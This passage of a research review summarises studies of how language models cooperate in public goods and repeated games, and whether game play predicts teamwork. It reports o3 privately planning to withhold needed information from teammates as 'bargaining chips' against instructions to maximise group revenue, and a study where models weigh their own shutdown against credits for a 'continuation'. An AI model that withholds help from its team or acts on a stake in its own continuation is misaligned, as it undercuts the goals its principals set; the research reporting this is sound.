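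Groups with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds without being told how many there would be. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and overall cooperation settled below 50%. So o1 did respond to its partners, but its cooperation rose by less than GPT-4o's fell.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. After ten rounds, average earnings were 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups. Four players who never contributed would end with 4,000 points between them, so these figures appear to count only the group's gain over that amount, which can't exceed another 4,000. If so, the all-GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as many points as the all-o1 groups, not five times as many.

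### Models instructed to maximise their own points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can free-ride without reasoning. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In one-shot games, including a three-player public goods game, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The version of Gemini that had to answer without any reasoning or explanation defected as consistently as the one that reasoned.

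But the prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points. In a one-shot public goods game that means contributing nothing, so the models were following instructions correctly. The result shows that recent models can find the selfish solution without reasoning at length, but not what they would do if nobody gave them a goal.

GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, but it contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's direct-answer trials. Tewolde and colleagues instructed it to maximise points, which could explain the difference. But they also had it reason step by step and used a smaller group, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that instruction.

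They then added rules that, in theory, allow even purely selfish players to sustain full cooperation. Under repetition, the same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under reputation, players had new partners each round but could see their partners' past choices. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as contributing for everyone only if everyone signs up. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

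In the public goods game, each player earned 1 point if nobody contributed and 1.5 if everyone did, so average earnings above 1 point measure how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved.

| Added rule | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Reputation, including the history of partners' earlier partners | 10% |
| Reputation, with partners' own history only | 17% |
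| Repetition | 33% |
| Mediation | 47% |
| Contracts | 88% |

Contracts work by changing the players' payoffs. In this game, contributing costs a player half a point. Suppose a contract requires each player to pay 0.3 points to every other player who contributes. A contributor collects 0.6 points from the other two, which more than covers the cost, so contributing is the selfish choice whatever the others do. If all three contribute, the payments cancel out.

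About 90% of the models' explanations in the public goods game mentioned the model's own payoff. Pursuing that payoff could lead them to cooperate under the added rules, so reasoning about self-interest need not produce free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned most became more common. Contributions became almost universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, and disappeared without an added rule.

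### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso argues that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its reasoning ability does. Anthropic's six models had an average cooperation rate of 55%, Google's six 32% and OpenAI's eight 28%. These averages cover ten games, including the three public goods games and four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence for ranking these influences is weak. Affonso supports the ranking with averages and ranges for each developer but does not analyze how much of the variation each factor explains. Individual OpenAI models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so the developer is often a poor predictor of a model's result. The nine frontier models also played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller models played each other as well, which makes comparisons between the two groups less reliable.

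Cooperation has not consistently risen or fallen in newer models either. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Even closely related releases differed, with GPT-5.3 at 23.0% and GPT-5.4 at 48.4%, though both figures come from small samples.

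Strategic reasoning should show most clearly in the last round of a game with a known length. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.6% to 56.9%, far above the usual human rate. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, also dropped, from 47.1% to 1.5%, so a model doesn't need training in reasoning to defect at the end.

Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. Claude's responses to other players also fit a simpler rule, which is to copy the opponent's previous move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. A model following this rule will cooperate in the last round with anyone who cooperated in the previous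 round.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Two of Affonso's comparisons test the same model with and without its thinking mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. DeepSeek's separate reasoning model, R1, cooperated more often than V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%), the reverse of what Li and Shirado found in their one-shot game.

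These small differences are consistent with the collapse in GPT-4o's cooperation. Affonso's games mostly ran for ten rounds, where cooperating early can be profitable, so a careful reasoner has a reason to contribute that it wouldn't have in a one-shot game. The standard versions also usually wrote some visible reasoning before choosing, so they differed less from thinking mode.

Reasoning can cause free-riding, but the firm evidence is limited to models that would otherwise cooperate and that reason before choosing in a one-shot game. Most likely, reasoning helps the model work out that it always earns more by keeping its tokens, and the model then treats its own earnings as the goal. Reasoning can do little to increase free-riding in a model that already free-rides without it, as Gemini 3 Flash did when told to maximise its points. It may also have little effect on a model that gives weight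 to the group's earnings, which could explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 93%.

Researchers could test this explanation by running one model with reasoning on and off in three conditions: told to maximise its own points, told to maximise the group's points, and given no goal. If reasoning mainly helps a model pursue whatever goal it has, it should increase free-riding in the first condition and contributions in the second. The third condition would then show which goal the model adopts by default.

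## What changes cooperation over repeated rounds, and does it predict teamwork?

How long a language model keeps cooperating depends on how much past play it can see and on what researchers ask it to consider before it chooses. Telling the model who its partner is can raise or lower cooperation. So far, how models play these games does little to predict how well they work in teams.

### How GPT-4 played repeated games

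Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, studied GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The models played 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each, with the options labelled by neutral letters. The researchers then looked closely at two games.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In an illustrative version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection.

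With the illustrative payoffs, GPT-4 would earn 45 points over the last nine rounds, compared with 27 if it had forgiven the program, but the pair's total would be 45 instead of 54. GPT-4's unforgiving play therefore gave it a high score, and such play also follows from backward induction when the number of rounds is known. Changing the labels or order of the options made no difference. But when Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round three.

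The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to do something together but prefer different activities. For example, going to the football together might be worth 2 points to one player and 1 to the other, going to the ballet together the reverse, and going separately nothing. People who play repeatedly often take turns, which here would give each player an average of 1.5 points a round. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a program that alternated, so it missed out on points in every second round.

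When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 was right from round five onward, but it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. Once the researchers made it predict before choosing, it alternated from round six. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes answers nearly identical each time, so these results describe single sequences of play, not averages over many games.

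### Asking models what they expect

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Behavior is Not Enough* that asking models what they expected the other players to do raised contributions in all four small models they tested, even though predicting the others correctly gives a selfish player in a public goods game no reason to contribute.

In one experiment, 12 copies of a model played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 points each per round and an MPCR of 0.4. After every round, each copy privately reported what it thought players typically contributed and what contribution it thought was socially acceptable. Its later prompts included these answers. Compared with games without these questions, average contributions rose by 0.58 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5-7B, 1.02 for Llama 3.1-8B and 1.39 for Mistral-7B. Adding group discussion or letting players' reputations shape the groups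 did not reliably increase contributions further.

Players also tended to move towards their own stated expectations. For each point by which the amount a player called "acceptable" exceeded its contribution, the player gave about 0.21 points more in the next round. Asking what is acceptable hints that some contributions are not, so the increase may come from that hint rather than from thinking about the other players. Muralidharan and colleagues asked both questions together, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

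A larger experiment found a much smaller benefit from prompting models to consider other players. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games, including a public goods game. They scored play from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). Prompts to reason about the other players' thinking moved the score by 0.035 towards the group's best outcome. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no detectable effect, and reasoning versions of the models did not play measurably more selfishly than ordinary ones.

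### How much history a model can see

Researchers can set how much a model remembers by changing how many past rounds its prompt includes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 0 to 80 in *The Memory Curse*, using seven open-weight models and four games. Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and that they should aim for the highest long-run total. The models wrote out their reasoning before every choice.

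Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed less often when they could see 80 past rounds than when they could see two, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rate fell by only about 1 percentage point.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
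| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |

A short history of previous rounds greatly increases cooperation, which fits the gains from repetition that Tewolde and colleagues found. Longer histories may reduce cooperation because a defection and any retaliation it provoked stay in the record for longer, such as 80 rounds instead of two.

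Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt was reducing cooperation in a trust game, in which one player invests money and another decides whether to return some of it. They replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, although the prompt still covered 80 rounds. The models were reacting to the play recorded in the prompt, much as human conditional cooperators react to how others play, so "curse" is a slightly unfair name for the effect. Withholding money from partners who have repeatedly defected is reasonable, even if it leaves everyone worse off.

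Removing the written reasoning usually made the decline in cooperation smaller. The largest difference was in a game other than the public goods game, where Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated without reasoning but cooperated only 6.9% of the time with it. In the public goods game, the same model contributed every time even when it reasoned before each choice.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-run benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its contribution rate rose from 50% to almost 100%, and cooperation rose in the other three games too. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

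These declines contrast with the flat or rising contributions that Bin Tareaf and Teo found over ten rounds. The longer games, the written reasoning and the instruction to maximise long-run points could each explain part of the difference.

### Where in training the decline arises

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training to find the source of the decline. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, and a further stage rewards answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Copies of each version played 200 rounds and could see at most the last two or the last 40 rounds.

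With 40 visible rounds, average contribution rates in the public goods game were:

| Stage | MPCR 0.8 | MPCR 0.6 | MPCR 0.5 | MPCR 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 39% | 35% | 34% |
| After further optimisation | 42% | 39% | 36% | 31% |

Most of the difference in cooperation between base and finished models is already present after supervised fine-tuning. That difference was measured at one history length, so isolating the effect of history requires comparing histories of two and 40 rounds. Averaged over six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after further optimisation. The additional drop of about 3 points after further optimisation is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

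Fine-tuning could lower cooperation by teaching models to take account of payoffs and past defections, rather than by making cooperative models selfish. The base models' contributions barely changed with the return, and a model choosing at random between contributing and keeping would contribute half the time, so some of them may hardly have been playing the game. But this can't fully explain the drop, because two of the seven base models cooperated noticeably less with longer histories, by 6.0 and 7.6 points.

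The comparison also can't show which training examples matter, because each family used different ones. Later training doesn't always lower cooperation, either. In one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of training to follow instructions raised cooperation at both history lengths. The model still reacted more strongly to history than its base version did.

Single-round tests can miss these differences. In single-round public goods games, the fully trained models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones, but in repeated play with 40 visible rounds they contributed 0.8 points less often, with wide variation between model families.

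In another test, the researchers gave all the models the same invented records and changed only the instructions about future rounds. The models contributed 73.7% of the time when told the round was the last, and 73.2% when told another would almost certainly follow. Affonso found that some larger models stop cooperating in a known final round, so this lack of effect may be limited to small models.

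### Telling players who their partners are

Playing against a copy of yourself could change what it makes sense to do, because the copy will probably choose as you do. In a two-player game with an MPCR of 0.8, contributing 10 points costs you 2, but you gain 6 if your contribution is a sign that the other player will also give 10, so even a selfish player might contribute.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in 20-round games with that return and 10 points a round. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, itself. They also told some models to prioritise their own payoff and others to prioritise the common good, and gave the rest only the rules.

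When both players were instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more if it was told it was playing a copy of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. That fits the argument above. But when both were instructed to favour the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less if it was told it was playing a copy, which the argument doesn't explain. When the players were given only the rules, being told this changed no model's average contribution by more than about half a point.

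The pattern weakened when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models who their partner was, and stopped asking for reasoning. Most differences shrank to less than a point, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally gave less when told their partner was a copy. In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to favour the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told its partners were copies, the reverse of the earlier effect.

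Labels also affect newer models' choices. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) found this in a different kind of task, where a model chose between packages of work that paid credits to itself and to another model, and any model that couldn't pay for its upkeep would shut down. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to its "continuation", but almost never to give them to its "fork", even though the prompts otherwise described the two identically, as duplicates of everything the model had seen so far.

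GPT Sol 5.6 gave away more credits when future partners would see its choices, which suggests some concern for reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other models' credits as highly as its own, whether or not its choices were public. When told that the test would run many times and that average credits would measure success, GPT Sol 5.6 became much less generous, while Claude Fable 5.1 favoured copies of itself. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models readily change their behaviour when a task is framed differently, so these tendencies may not appear in other settings.

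People seem to care less about the label, at least when they can't see what each member does. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three with a fourth, computer-controlled player labelled either human or AI. This player was a simple program, not a language model, that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The groups played ten rounds with 100 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.375.

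Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 under both labels. People in the AI-labelled groups gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The result passed the researchers' test for a difference smaller than 5 tokens, but they had not registered that margin in advance. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the analysis treated people in the same group as independent.

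Participants saw only the group's total, and their contributions did not differ significantly between groups where the program gave everything and groups where it gave nothing. If one member's behaviour made so little difference, its label was unlikely to have a larger effect. Mutzner and colleagues point to an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

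### Do the games predict teamwork?

If an AI's choices in a game are to predict its behavior at work, they should at least predict its choices when the same game is described differently. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven one-shot games, including a public goods game. They wrote many versions of each game with the same payoffs but different settings and styles. They then fitted a simple statistical model of an AI's choices to some versions, used it to predict choices in another, and compared it with a model fitted directly to that version.

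Predictions from other versions were often worse, which is a problem for treating a contribution rate measured with one prompt as a trait of the model. Step-by-step reasoning made behaviour more consistent on average, though not in every case, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

Kumar and colleagues directly compared how models played games with how they worked in teams. After their 41 models had played the six games, teams of agents built from the same models analysed invented scientific datasets and wrote reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence and shared one computing budget. The researchers ran this more than 17,000 times and scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

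Contributions in the public goods game had a mixed relationship with the results. Models that gave one standard deviation more to their group's pool scored 0.15 higher on quality, but 0.05 lower on accuracy and 0.27 lower on completeness. These estimates adjust for the other games, model size and scores on standard benchmarks. The most consistent predictor was how much models took in a game where players draw on a shared pool to improve their own part of a joint product. Models that took more did worse on all three measures.

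Kumar and colleagues describe these as associations, and even the associations call for some caution. Every run of a model shares the same game scores, so there are effectively only 41 cases for comparing 11 characteristics of the models. Two of the games were nearly the same, except that one let players punish each other, yet their estimated effects on quality were large and opposite (+0.65 and −0.52). This often happens when two measures overlap too much for a regression to separate them.

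Public goods games may also test the wrong thing, because much of the help that colleagues give each other requires almost no sacrifice. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task around this kind of help in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their own tasks. Agents could send a piece without penalty and still keep it, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

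The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness to help from inability to do the work. The models only had to answer requests when those were automatic, and only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks when the answers were.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
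| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but often failed to send information. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding pieces or using them as leverage, as in "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. o3 gained nothing directly by withholding, so the selfish logic of a public goods game can't explain its behaviour, and it seems to have treated a shared project as a negotiation.

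The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret because automating the requests may itself have disrupted its play. It answered 95% of requests in normal play but completed far fewer tasks when the requests were automatic. Yadav and colleagues also report that general ability did not predict performance (r = 0.16), but they tested only eight models and could easily have missed a real relationship.

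Simple changes helped the weaker teams. Telling the agents to ask for what they needed, send what others requested, and submit immediately doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks, still half of what the simple program achieved.
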